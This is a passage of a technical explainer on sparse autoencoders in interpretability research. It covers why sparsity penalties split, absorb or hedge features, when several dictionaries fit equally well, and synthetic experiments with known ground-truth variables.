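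If each connection exists with probability $p$, a third active input reaches about a fraction $p$ of the neurons in the average. The construction makes $p$ smaller as the layer gets wider, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ neurons (ignoring a logarithmic factor), while leaving enough neurons connected to each pair. Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active inputs, every AND can be read to within an error $\epsilon$ using a number of neurons proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ times a power of $\log m$. The layer must be wider when the inputs are themselves in superposition. The paper's abstract gives a width of about $m^{2/3}$ and its theorem gives about $\sqrt{m}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, both far below the number of pairs.

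They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already allows such readings. Each reading adds up the neurons to which both inputs connect with the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, the rate that the pooling formula gives for independent errors. Trained networks could therefore plausibly use this kind of redundancy, but the proof does not show that they do, because suitable weights can exist without any later layer using them. The results also cover only binary variables and describe how the error scales in very wide layers, so they do not predict the error in a particular model.

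A computation that runs through several layers needs more redundancy. Suppose a network of width $D$ contains $T$ small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, with $Td > D$ so that they have to share neurons. At most $z$ circuits are active on any input. A designer can copy each circuit neuron into $S$ network neurons, arrange the copies so that neurons from two different circuits never share more than one network neuron, and read each circuit neuron back by averaging its copies. One active circuit can then add at most $1/S$ of its activation to a reading of another, and $z$ of them can add at most $z/S$, so $S$ has to be well above $z$ to keep the worst-case interference small.

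However, extra copies do not reduce the typical error. The probability that two circuit neurons share a network neuron is about $S^2 d/D$, and when they do, the squared leak is $1/S^2$ of the squared signal. The factors of $S^2$ cancel, so the typical error is about $\sqrt{zd/D}$ for any $S$. In a layer of fixed width, adding redundancy therefore makes leaks smaller but more frequent.

From the second layer onwards, the leak into inactive circuits can return to the active ones as noise of typical size $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$, which must stay well below the signal. With $D = 10{,}000$, $d = 10$, $z = 5$ and $T = 2{,}000$, and ignoring constant factors, the leak is about 0.07 in the first layer and the returning noise is about 0.1 in the second. The noise accumulates to about 0.3 by the tenth layer. For the worst-affected circuit and input, the estimated noise is already about 0.6 in the second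 layer.

These figures assume that small disturbances don't affect inactive circuits, which the flat part of the ReLU makes possible. Otherwise, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, or 1.4 in this example. The figures also assume that the circuits sharing a neuron change from layer to layer. If the same circuits shared neurons in every layer, their errors would be correlated and the total error would be larger, for the same reason that correlation limits the benefit of pooling neurons.

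Apart from the leaks, the $S$ copies of a circuit neuron rise and fall together, like the coffee variable written along two directions. An SAE trained on such a layer could therefore reconstruct them with one feature. The redundancy would appear only in how many neurons that feature's decoder direction spreads across.

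## Why training divides one variable among several features

No sparsity method limits how many features can represent one variable, so training keeps or removes a group of features that represent the same variable according to the group's effect on the loss. The table compares the sparsity penalty for two features with the penalty for one, given the same reconstruction of a single input. Every decoder direction has length one, every variable has value 1, and the coefficient $\lambda$ is left out.

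| Arrangement | L1, two features | L1, one feature | Active, two features | Active, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, always fire together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Perpendicular directions, always fire together | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| Same direction, never fire together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General and specific variable, both present | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |

One feature can only replace two if it contributes the sum of their vectors to the reconstruction, so its activation has to equal the length of that sum. If the two vectors are perpendicular and each has length one, the new activation is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, replacing two features with one frees a slot for another feature, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

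### Features that always fire together

Suppose two features have the same decoder direction and activations $a$ and $1-a$. Their total L1 penalty is 1 for any $a$ between 0 and 1, so the penalty doesn't push training to shift all the activity to one feature. An L0 penalty does, because it is lower when only one of the two is active.

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) claims the opposite, that L1 suppresses a redundant copy because the copy increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction. This is true when the copy fires on top of a feature already at full strength, but then the sum is too large and the reconstruction error alone would correct it. Once the two features share the activity, lowering one means raising the other by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change.

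Zhang and Wang argue that sparsity removes duplicate encoders but not duplicate decoders. Two features with nearly the same encoder fire on the same inputs at the same strength $f$, so a single feature with decoder $d_i + d_j$ could replace them, with the same reconstruction and a smaller penalty. If decoders must have length one, however, the merged direction has to be rescaled, and the L1 cost changes from $2f$ to

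$$f\,\lVert d_i + d_j \rVert = f\sqrt{2 + 2c}$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Merging saves 29% at $c = 0$, 13% at $c = 0.5$, 2.5% at $c = 0.9$ and nothing at $c = 1$. The claim about encoders therefore holds for L0 and TopK, which save a full slot at any cosine. Under L1 it fails for exact duplicates, the most redundant pairs of all.

An L1 penalty can even produce such duplicates. If two perpendicular features always fire together at 1, turning both decoders towards their sum steadily lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, which it reaches when the two directions coincide. Both features are still active at that point, so the L0 count stays at 2 throughout the turn. It drops only when one feature switches off completely, which doesn't lower the L1 penalty any further.

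Merging two features is correct if both represent the same variable, but it is a mistake if the network has two variables that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* noted that reconstruction alone cannot separate such variables. When the two variables keep a fixed proportion, the sparsity penalties also favor merging, because the merged feature has a lower penalty under both L1 and L0. If the proportion varies, a single direction cannot reproduce both values, so merging makes the reconstruction less accurate.

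### Why nothing removes shards

Shards share a decoder direction but fire in different contexts. On any input where colour matters, one "colour and some context" feature fires at 1, just as a general colour feature would. Both penalties are computed per input and then averaged, so one feature that fires on a hundred inputs incurs the same penalty as two that each fire on a different fifty. The second half of Zhang and Wang's argument, that the objective does not penalise duplicate decoders, is therefore right under every common penalty as long as the duplicates never fire on the same input.

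*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes splitting and absorption to this lack of any connection between inputs, and adds a penalty that connects them. For each feature, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch, then adds these values across features. A feature that fires at 1 on all of 100 inputs adds 10 to the penalty. If two features split those inputs evenly, each adds 7.07, for a total of 14.1. To avoid merging unrelated features, the method applies the penalty only to each feature and its nearest neighbour in decoder direction, and weights it by the square of their cosine similarity.

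Shards are possible because a feature's encoder direction is only weakly related to the concept its decoder writes. Zhang and Wang point out that a transformer's activations cluster around a common mean direction, and that a feature whose encoder pointed anywhere near that direction would fire on almost every input. Sparse features therefore have encoders nearly perpendicular to the mean. These encoders mark boundaries between inputs and don't represent the concept itself, so many different encoders can accompany the same decoder direction.

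In one TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M, for example, Zhang and Wang found a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their encoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.21, and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74.

Two other factors can break the tie in favour of shards. Some training methods add a term that revives features that never fire. Zhang and Wang suggest that this may encourage sharding, since a surplus feature that replaces another on some of its inputs is no longer dead and adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. Shards can also improve the reconstruction when the inputs that involve colour lie on several sides of the rest. A single encoder has a flat boundary and would miss some of those sides, but separate shards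 can cover them.

Real shards also need not be exactly parallel. If the network represents the context along a separate direction, a single shard can represent both colour and context, replacing two active features with one. Splitting colour into shards then gives a lower training loss rather than an equal one, by the same arithmetic that produces absorption.

### How absorption lowers the cost

In the earlier example of "short", suppose that the word's own direction is perpendicular to the "starts with S" direction and that both variables have the value 1. A faithful dictionary, with one feature for each variable, has an L1 penalty of 2 on "short". In the absorbing dictionary, only the "short" feature fires, and its decoder points halfway between the two directions. Its activation is 1.41, so the penalty is also 1.41. The two dictionaries have the same penalty on every other word that starts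 with S.

Under L1, training can reach the absorbing dictionary by a gradual descent. Jin and colleagues describe intermediate stages with a number $\alpha$, the share of the general variable that the specific feature has taken over. The cost on "short" is

$$(1-\alpha) + \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1}$$

which falls from 2 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$. The number of active features stays at 2 until the general feature falls silent at $\alpha = 1$.

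Absorption reduces the average sparsity penalty only modestly because the specific variable is rare. In a toy test of absorption, Chanin and colleagues let the general variable occur on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. With those frequencies, absorption reduces the average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27 per input and the average number of active features from 0.30 to 0.25. Because absorption doesn't increase reconstruction error, even a small reduction in the penalty gives the absorbing dictionary a lower training loss.

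Jin and colleagues conclude that L1 and TopK strictly favour complete absorption. Their calculation assumes that the specific feature can match the combined vector exactly on every input, but a feature has only one decoder direction, so this is possible only if the ratio between the two variables is constant. Suppose instead that the general variable ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 while the specific one stays at 1. The specific feature can absorb 0.5 of the general variable and leave the rest to the general feature. When the general variable is at 1, this reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.62, so L1 still favours partial absorption. However, both features are still active on almost every input, and a TopK SAE can use one feature instead of two only by accepting some reconstruction error.

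Absorption also requires that the specific variable never occur without the general one. Otherwise the absorbing feature would write "starts with S" on inputs where it is false. With a spare feature, however, the same saving is available for any two variables that sometimes coincide. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, along perpendicular directions, three features can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad \sqrt 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

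One feature fires when only the first variable occurs, another when only the second occurs, and a third when both occur. The third feature's decoder points halfway between the two variables' directions. At most one of the three features is active at a time. Each variable has two features, although the network represented it along one direction.

Splitting results from the same tradeoff, applied to every case in a category. Suppose every mathematical text concerns either algebra or geometry, and the network has a direction for mathematics and one for each subject. A small dictionary may have room only for a "mathematics" feature. A larger one could add "algebra" and "geometry" features beside it, with two features active on each text, but training favors folding the mathematics direction into both and dropping the general feature, because then only one feature is active on each text. The larger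 dictionary would then have no feature for mathematics, even though the network still had a direction for it.

### Why general and specific features cannot coexist

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, turns this reasoning into a theorem about L1 dictionaries. He assumes decoder directions of length one and allows the activations to take whatever nonnegative values minimise the loss on each input, instead of requiring an encoder to compute them. For two features $i$ and $j$ in a locally optimal dictionary, his condition becomes

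$$\min_{f_i = 0} \frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\mu_j} \;\le\; -\,d_i \cdot d_j \;\le\; \max_{f_i = 0} \frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\mu_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average activation of feature $j$, which is zero on some inputs, and the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which feature $i$ is silent.

If the features are sparse and independent, $f_j$ keeps its usual range, from zero to well above twice its average, when $i$ is inactive. The permitted interval then includes all values from $-1$ to 1, so any decoder cosine is allowed. But if $j$ is "short" and $i$ is "starts with S", then $f_j$ is always zero when $i$ is inactive. The interval is then the single point $-1$, and the two features can coexist only if their decoder directions are identical.

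A small change to the dictionary shows why. Lower the general activation by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the specific one, and add $\varepsilon$ times the general direction to the specific decoder. The reconstruction stays the same. After rescaling the specific decoder to length one, the L1 cost on that input changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\,(1 - c)\,f_{\text{specific}}$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine. This is negative unless $c = 1$, so the faithful pair is never a local minimum. For independent variables the same step would push the general activation below zero on inputs where the specific variable occurs alone, and the SAE does not allow negative activations.

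Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He found no violation among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 sufficiently active features on the text collection used for training. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to other layers, to French or German Wikipedia, or to computer code. For instance, a feature that had responded to French loanwords fired throughout French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" fired. This fits the idea that the objective removes hierarchies from an SAE's training data. The lack of a general feature in a large dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network has no general variable.

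The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that satisfies it may still be far from optimal. The theorem also covers only L1 dictionaries with ideal activations, not the particular effects of TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

### How far splitting can go

Dorrell also shows that a larger dictionary can keep lowering the L1 penalty by splitting features until each ray of data has its own. Whenever two features with different directions fire on an input, the vector they produce together is shorter than the sum of their activations, so a single feature pointing along that vector would produce it with a smaller penalty. With enough spare features, repeating this replacement leaves at most one active feature per input.

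Inputs that differ only in strength can share a feature, because they lie on the same ray from the SAE's constant offset. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss needs about one feature per ray, and it can ignore points within about $\lambda$ of the offset. The number of features depends on how the data spread around the offset and has no direct connection to the number of variables in the network.

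By contrast, Dorrell proves that one or two features are always enough for a variable confined to a single line. When $\lambda$ is small, the best offset is the variable's median. If the variable takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, that value is the median, so all other values lie on one side of it and one feature is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the best dictionary uses two features with opposite directions. These two features form a group in which neither covers the variable's whole range, although the network has only one direction for the variable.

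A rare variable such as "about coffee" is below this threshold, so if it varies only in strength, an L1 penalty does not favor splitting it. If four features carry it anyway, it is probably because training never resolved a tie, some contexts add their own directions, or the encoder cannot pick out all the relevant inputs with one boundary.

### When a variable fills several dimensions

Some variables, such as the day of the week, occupy a plane or a larger subspace, and then it is unclear even which directions the features should have. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the basic argument for an autoencoder without ReLU or a sparsity penalty. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and let $Q$ be any rotation. The dictionary $W' = WQ$ gives

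$$W'W'^{\top} = W Q Q^{\top} W^{\top} = W W^{\top}$$

so both dictionaries reconstruct every input identically. Their coordinates differ, with $z' = Q^{\top} z$. An analyst who reads all the coordinates loses nothing, because any linear reading of $z$ has an exact counterpart for $z'$. One who reads a single coordinate may lose a great deal. If the first coordinate carries a signal by itself, a rotation by 45 degrees spreads it over two coordinates, each with 0.71 of its original size.

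A sparsity penalty sometimes selects one of these rotations. If two variables in a plane are never active together, features along their own directions have an L1 penalty of 1, compared with 1.41 for features turned by 45 degrees. But if the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, every rotation has the same average L1 penalty of $4/\pi$, or about 1.27. Activations cannot be negative, so covering the plane with perpendicular axes takes four features, one pointing each way along each axis, and two of them are active on almost every input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes pairs of directions with a cosine close to 1 or $-1$ as a known obstacle to identifying a dictionary uniquely.

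An L0 penalty depends only on the number of active features, so it gives the same value to more rotations of a dictionary than an L1 penalty does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in some models, the most important features recur less reliably across retrainings under TopK and JumpReLU than under L1. The larger number of tied rotations may partly explain this result.

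Adding more directions in the plane also lowers the L1 penalty. On the same circle, eight evenly spaced features reduce the average penalty from 1.27 to 1.05, and sixteen reduce it to 1.01, because each input is closer to one of the directions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version for data spread evenly over a sphere in a subspace. If perpendicular directions span the subspace, adding any other direction within it strictly lowers the L1 loss, provided the penalty is not weighted too heavily. The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input and does not apply to TopK.

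For such data, exact duplicates are not stable under L1. Dalili and Mahdavi show that rotating a duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss, because the new direction fits nearby inputs better. Duplicates of a one-dimensional variable can stay where they are because there are no nearby inputs to fit. In two or more dimensions, duplicates should move apart and spread across the variable's range.

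### Many dictionaries with the same loss

Rotations are one example of a wider problem, which Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse for networks that fit the linear representation hypothesis perfectly, with nonnegative variables along fixed directions $u_j$. In their setting, the SAE has no biases, its loss is the reconstruction error alone, and the variables are so rare that inputs with two or more of them hardly matter. The loss is then zero if and only if the SAE reconstructs each direction presented alone:

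$$u_j = D\,\sigma(E u_j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder weights, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU or TopK. When the dictionary has more features than the network has variables, these equations have many solutions, including some where the reconstruction is perfect but no feature matches any variable. Low error therefore cannot show that an SAE has found the network's own directions, even when the network is known to have them.

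Training may also stop short of zero loss. Tang and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, as long as the set of variables that activates each feature doesn't change. Some poor dictionaries are at both minima. In their example, the network has two variables with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One feature fires on both and writes $(0.5, 0.5)$, while a second feature never fires. The loss is 1, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce it unless the change alters which variables activate which feature.

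They also explain absorption in this way. If some encoder can make one feature fire on all breeds of dog, then another encoder can give one breed its own feature and use the original feature for the other breeds, and training can get stuck in such an arrangement. This shows that such arrangements are possible, but not that training reaches them. The L1 calculation is a better explanation because, in that calculation, absorption lowers the loss and the faithful dictionary is not a local minimum.

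The assumption that variables are rarely active is also a strong one. For $n$ variables, each active with probability $p$, the theorem requires $p \le 1/n$. It bounds the error of the approximation by $n^2p^2$ times the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. At $p = 1/n$ the bound equals that largest squared error, so it is informative only when $p$ is much smaller. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, 1,000 variables are each active on about 1% of inputs, ten times the limit of 0.1%.

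### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

The theories so far assume that the network has one correct list of variables. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has described a case in which it has two. Suppose a layer represents 50 attributes of animals, such as size, colour and furriness, along 50 perpendicular directions. It also represents 1,000 particular animals, each as a combination of the attribute directions, so the vector for "elephant" combines large, grey and so on in the right amounts. Later layers use both kinds of variable. For example, some respond to greyness, and others to how closely the activation vector matches "elephant".

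Every activation vector in this space then has two complete descriptions:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{1000} c_j\,a_j = \sum_{i=1}^{50} c'_i\,u_i$$

The $a_j$ are the animal vectors and the $u_i$ the attribute directions. If a dictionary contained all 1,050 directions and every feature fired at the value the network reads, the reconstruction would be $2x$ instead of $x$. To reconstruct $x$, the dictionary has to use only the animal vectors or only the attribute directions, or divide the activity between the two sets. In each case, some activations differ from the network's values. Bushnaq concludes that no single dictionary of this kind can recover both sets of magnitudes.

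The sparsity penalty decides which set survives. If the elephant vector has length one and all 50 attributes contribute equally in size, the animal description needs one feature at an L1 cost of 1. The attribute description needs 50 features, each at about 0.14, for a total of 7.07. An SAE with enough features would therefore learn the animals, and no feature for grey would fire on an elephant. The attribute would still be recoverable as a weighted sum over the animal features,

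$$c'_{\text{grey}} = \sum_{j=1}^{1000} c_j\,(a_j \cdot u_{\text{grey}})$$

which makes it a distributed variable in the dictionary, although the network represents it along one direction.

One reply objected that sparse coding is designed for this situation. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, an L1 penalty can recover the right ones even when there are more directions than dimensions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for this. If a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, is greater than $2m$, then a vector has at most one description that uses $m$ or fewer directions.

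The attributes do not meet the condition. Any 51 vectors in a 50-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark of the combined dictionary is at most 51 and the guarantee covers only descriptions with at most 25 active directions. The description by animals can stay within that limit, but the one by attributes uses up to 50 directions at once. Bushnaq made the same point in reply, saying that only the animals are sparse. Even where the guarantee applies, it identifies a single description, and he argues that the network uses two.

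A second objection is that the animal cannot be a separate variable with its own value if the attributes can take any values, because changing them also changes how well the vector matches "elephant". This is correct, and it means that the animals add no information to the attributes. They can still matter to the computation if later layers respond to a close match with "elephant" and ignore the individual attributes. Whether any real network uses both descriptions this way is an empirical question, but comparing how well they reconstruct the layer's activations cannot answer it, because both do so perfectly.

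## Experiments in which the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the variables inside a language model, so a researcher who finds five SAE features about coffee cannot check how many there should be. With synthetic data, researchers can check because they choose the variables, their directions and how often each occurs. They train an SAE on the resulting vectors and compare its features with the variables they chose. If the data contain one direction for a variable but the SAE spreads it over several features, the SAE introduced the split.

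### Absorption with four variables

The researchers who first described absorption built a simple test of this kind in October 2024. They gave four variables random perpendicular directions of length one in a space of 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Each variable had the value 1 when it occurred, which was on 25% of inputs for the first and 5% for each of the other three. They trained an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these vectors.

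When the variables were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The next experiment made the second variable occur only with the first, still on 5% of inputs. On inputs with only the first (general) variable, its feature fired at 0.99. On inputs with both, that feature did not fire, and the feature for the second (specific) variable fired at 1.42, the value the loss arithmetic gives for complete absorption. The SAE had enough features and the directions did not overlap, so neither a shortage of features nor interference can explain the result.

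Real variables rarely have the same value every time they are active. When the general variable varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, absorption became partial, as the loss calculation predicts when the ratio between the two variables is not constant. With both variables at 1, the specific feature fired at 1.37 and the general feature at 0.20. The general feature fired at 0.10 when its variable was 0.90 and did not fire when it was 0.75, while the specific feature stayed at 1.37 in all three cases. To read the general variable on such inputs, an analyst has to add the specific feature's activation to the general feature's, weighted by how much of the general direction the specific feature's decoder contains.

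The general feature can also stop firing on inputs that contain both variables when the specific variable sometimes occurs alone. In another version of the experiment, 5% of the specific variable's occurrences came without the general one. At an L1 coefficient of 0.005, both features fired when both variables occurred, although the general feature reached only 0.61. At 0.02, the general feature was silent on those inputs and the specific feature fired at 1.40. When the specific variable occurred alone, its feature fired at 0.70. If that feature's decoder points halfway between the two directions, the reconstruction then contains about half of the specific variable and about half of the general one, which is absent from the input. If such inputs are rare and the L1 coefficient is high enough, the reduction in the penalty outweighs this error.

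### What tied encoders changed

Absorption requires the encoder and the decoder to differ. The general feature's encoder has a negative component along the specific direction, which its decoder lacks, and the specific feature's decoder includes the general direction, which its encoder lacks. Tied weights prevent this by making the encoder and decoder directions the same. In the four-variable test, an SAE with tied weights recovered every variable despite the co-occurrence.

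The researchers also represented ten variables in nine dimensions, so the directions overlapped, with cosine similarities of about 0.1 in absolute value. An untied SAE still absorbed the general variable. The tied SAE again found the right directions but no longer reconstructed the data perfectly. This is expected, because a tied encoder cannot adjust its directions to avoid the overlap.

The researchers then trained tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found features that looked like mixtures. To find out why, they went back to synthetic data and gave the SAE more or fewer features than there were variables.

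With too many features, the untied SAE did badly even on independent variables. The data had four variables, each occurring on 20% of inputs, and the SAE had eight features. Two of the four surplus features died, one duplicated another feature, and one fired when two of the variables occurred together, replacing their separate features. That pair occurs together on only 4% of inputs, but a spare feature lets the SAE represent it with one active feature instead of two. The tied SAE matched one feature to each variable and left the other four dead.

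Tying the encoder and decoder weights stopped helping when the SAE had too few features. The researchers trained SAEs with five features on 20 perpendicular variables, each more frequent but smaller than the one before. Squared error is lowest when the five features represent the five variables with the largest frequency times squared size. When all 20 variables were independent, both tied and untied SAEs learned exactly those five variables.

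Next, the researchers took a variable too small to get its own feature and made it occur whenever either of two larger ones did. The tied SAE put some of the small variable into both of the larger variables' features. It also gave each of those features a negative amount of the other larger variable, probably because the small variable would otherwise count twice on inputs where both features fired. The small variable had a single direction in the data but ended up distributed over two features. All five learned directions were still perpendicular, so a penalty on decoder overlap would not have corrected this.

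When the shared variable was instead the one with the largest product of frequency and squared size, the SAE represented three variables with two mixed features. This freed up a feature, which the SAE used to represent a variable it had previously ignored.

### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this mixing and studied it in an SAE with a single feature. Their data contained two variables with perpendicular directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and each variable had the value 1 when it occurred. The first occurred on 25% of inputs. They varied only how often the second occurred when the first was present and when it was absent.

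| Relation | $v_2$ when $v_1$ occurs | $v_2$ when $v_1$ is absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $v_1$ only |
| $v_2$ requires $v_1$ | 20% | never | $v_1$ and about a quarter as much $v_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | $v_1$ and some $v_2$, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | $v_1$ and a negative amount of $v_2$ |

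Ordinary regression accounts for the pattern. Suppose the feature fires at 1 exactly when $v_1$ occurs. The SAE can then predict $v_2$ only with a constant $b$ in its offset and an amount $a$ that the feature adds when it fires. The squared error is smallest when

$$b = P(v_2 \mid \text{not } v_1), \qquad a = P(v_2 \mid v_1) - P(v_2 \mid \text{not } v_1)$$

For the four rows, $a$ is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and $-0.1$. In the independent case $b$ is 0.2. Matching this, Chanin and colleagues found that the decoder bias had learned the direction of $v_2$ at a strength of 0.2. They compare the bias to a feature that is always on and so is in a hierarchy with every other variable.

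The regression holds the encoder fixed. In the experiment the encoder also turned towards $v_2$, by about as much as the decoder. To see where this leads, take a tied feature at an angle $\theta$ from $v_1$ towards $v_2$, and let $v_1$ occur alone on 30% of inputs and with $v_2$ on another 10%. The feature then reproduces

$$0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

of the average squared length of the data, which is 0.5. The maximum is at an angle of about 17 degrees, where the squared error is 0.070. At zero degrees, where the feature matches $v_1$ exactly, the error is 0.100. If the two variables instead occur together on 30% of inputs and $v_1$ alone on 10%, the best angle is 40 degrees and the error falls from 0.300 to 0.046. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found its minimum between the two directions each time, with or without a sparsity penalty.

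At 17 degrees the feature still fires on every input that contains $v_1$, at 0.96 when $v_1$ is alone and at 1.25 when both occur. When $v_1$ is alone, the feature also adds 0.28 of $v_2$ to the reconstruction, even though $v_2$ is absent. An analyst who looked only at when the feature fires would miss this error and call it a perfect detector for $v_1$, but the error matters if someone uses the decoder direction to steer the network.

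A higher L1 penalty helps only in the positively correlated case. In that case, mixing in some $v_2$ makes the feature fire on inputs that contain $v_2$ alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. If $v_2$ never occurs alone, or if the mixed-in amount is negative, there is no extra firing to discourage.

Absorption is caused by the sparsity penalty when both variables have features, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows. Hedging is caused by the reconstruction error when one of the variables has no feature, and it gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, so making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption increases hedging. Hedging also needs only a correlation between the variables, whereas absorption needs one to imply the other, at least nearly always. According to Chanin and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each inner portion of the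 dictionary behaves like a very narrow SAE.

To look for the effect in language models, they took SAEs trained on 250 million tokens, added 64 new features, and trained for another 250 million tokens. They also trained a copy of each SAE for the same additional tokens without adding features. If an old feature had contained part of a variable that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should have moved along the new feature's direction. They measured this movement relative to the copy and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. For Gemma-2-2B, the remaining movement was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer than in wide ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 features. The number of active features and the layer had much less effect than dictionary size.

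The trend with width would be expected from hedging, but the measure cannot distinguish hedging from the rearrangement of tiles. If several features divide a circle between them and a new feature takes over part of it, the best directions for the neighbouring features also shift, even though no second variable was mixed into them. This could account for some of the movement in narrow dictionaries.

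### Correlated words in a compressed network

In the tests so far, the experimenters fixed the directions and made them perpendicular or nearly so. A network learns its own directions, and correlations between variables also affect which directions it learns. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to represent the network, not the SAE. Its method, Bag-of-Words Superposition, uses the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues but replaces the made-up variables with words from real text.

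They split the text of Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 records (lines or paragraphs) and noted which of the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out stop words such as "the", appeared in each block. Every block becomes a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, and about 1.6 million blocks served for training. The autoencoder compresses the list into $m$ numbers and rebuilds each word's value as

$$\hat x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

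where $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$. The sum over the other words is the interference, which in the original toy models was noise for the ReLU to filter out.

When words are correlated, interference between them can be part of the signal. Suppose two words always appear together and a network has one dimension for both. If each has a weight of 0.71, then both $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ and $w_1 \cdot w_2$ are 0.5. When the words appear, each reading gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. The network is therefore redundant even without an SAE, since deleting the first word's own contribution would lower its reading only to 0.5.

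In general, the best autoencoder without a ReLU has $W^{\top}W = P$, where $P$ projects the data onto their first $m$ principal components, the directions in which they vary most. If the data vary in no more than $m$ directions, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference on word $i$ is $(1 - P_{ii})\,x_i$, which is proportional to the signal $x_i$, measured from its average. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a linear decoder can recover the variables. Non-linear superposition requires a decoder with a non-linearity such as a ReLU to recover them.

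Real text varies in more than $m$ directions, though most of the variation lies in a few. The remaining variation causes errors, such as a small positive value for a word that is absent. The ReLU and a negative bias are still needed to remove these false positives, so the two mechanisms operate together.

How the autoencoder arranges the feature directions depends on how much it has to compress them. In a small test with 12 variables whose correlations formed a ring, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the directions in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposed pairs and the ReLU removed the interference, as in the original toy models. With 12 dimensions, every variable had its own axis.

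Weight decay, a common training penalty on the size of the weights, also favours the correlated arrangement. Filtering out interference requires every direction to have a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of variables. For the projection, they add up to only $m$, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is roughly 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for the projection.

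The results on words follow the same pattern. With 200 dimensions, directions for related words (verbs, names, sports) formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when training included weight decay. This comparison rests on two-dimensional maps, which can exaggerate how separate groups are. The evidence on months is more direct. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve month names formed a ring. The same ring appears in the word counts, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. "Christmas" lies on the same side as "December", so when "December" is present, the reading for "Christmas" rises. If all twelve months appear in a block, their effects on "Christmas" cancel.

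An SAE that recovered these directions perfectly would therefore have groups of features with overlapping decoders, although it had not divided any variable.

### Curved variables and the number of active features

For a variable that fills several dimensions, a group of features is unavoidable, and the experimenter can ask how small the group is. Bhalla and colleagues generate data for this by adding up points from several shapes. Each activation vector is

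$$x = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(\theta_i)$$

where $S$ is the small set of shapes present on that input, $\theta_i$ is a position on shape $i$, and $g_i$ maps the position to a vector within a flat subspace of $k_i$ dimensions. A circle has one coordinate but needs $k_i = 2$. If every shape is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

They then prove when a small group of features captures a shape, in the sense defined earlier. The theorem has three conditions:

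- Some $k$ decoder directions span exactly the $k$-dimensional subspace that contains the shape.
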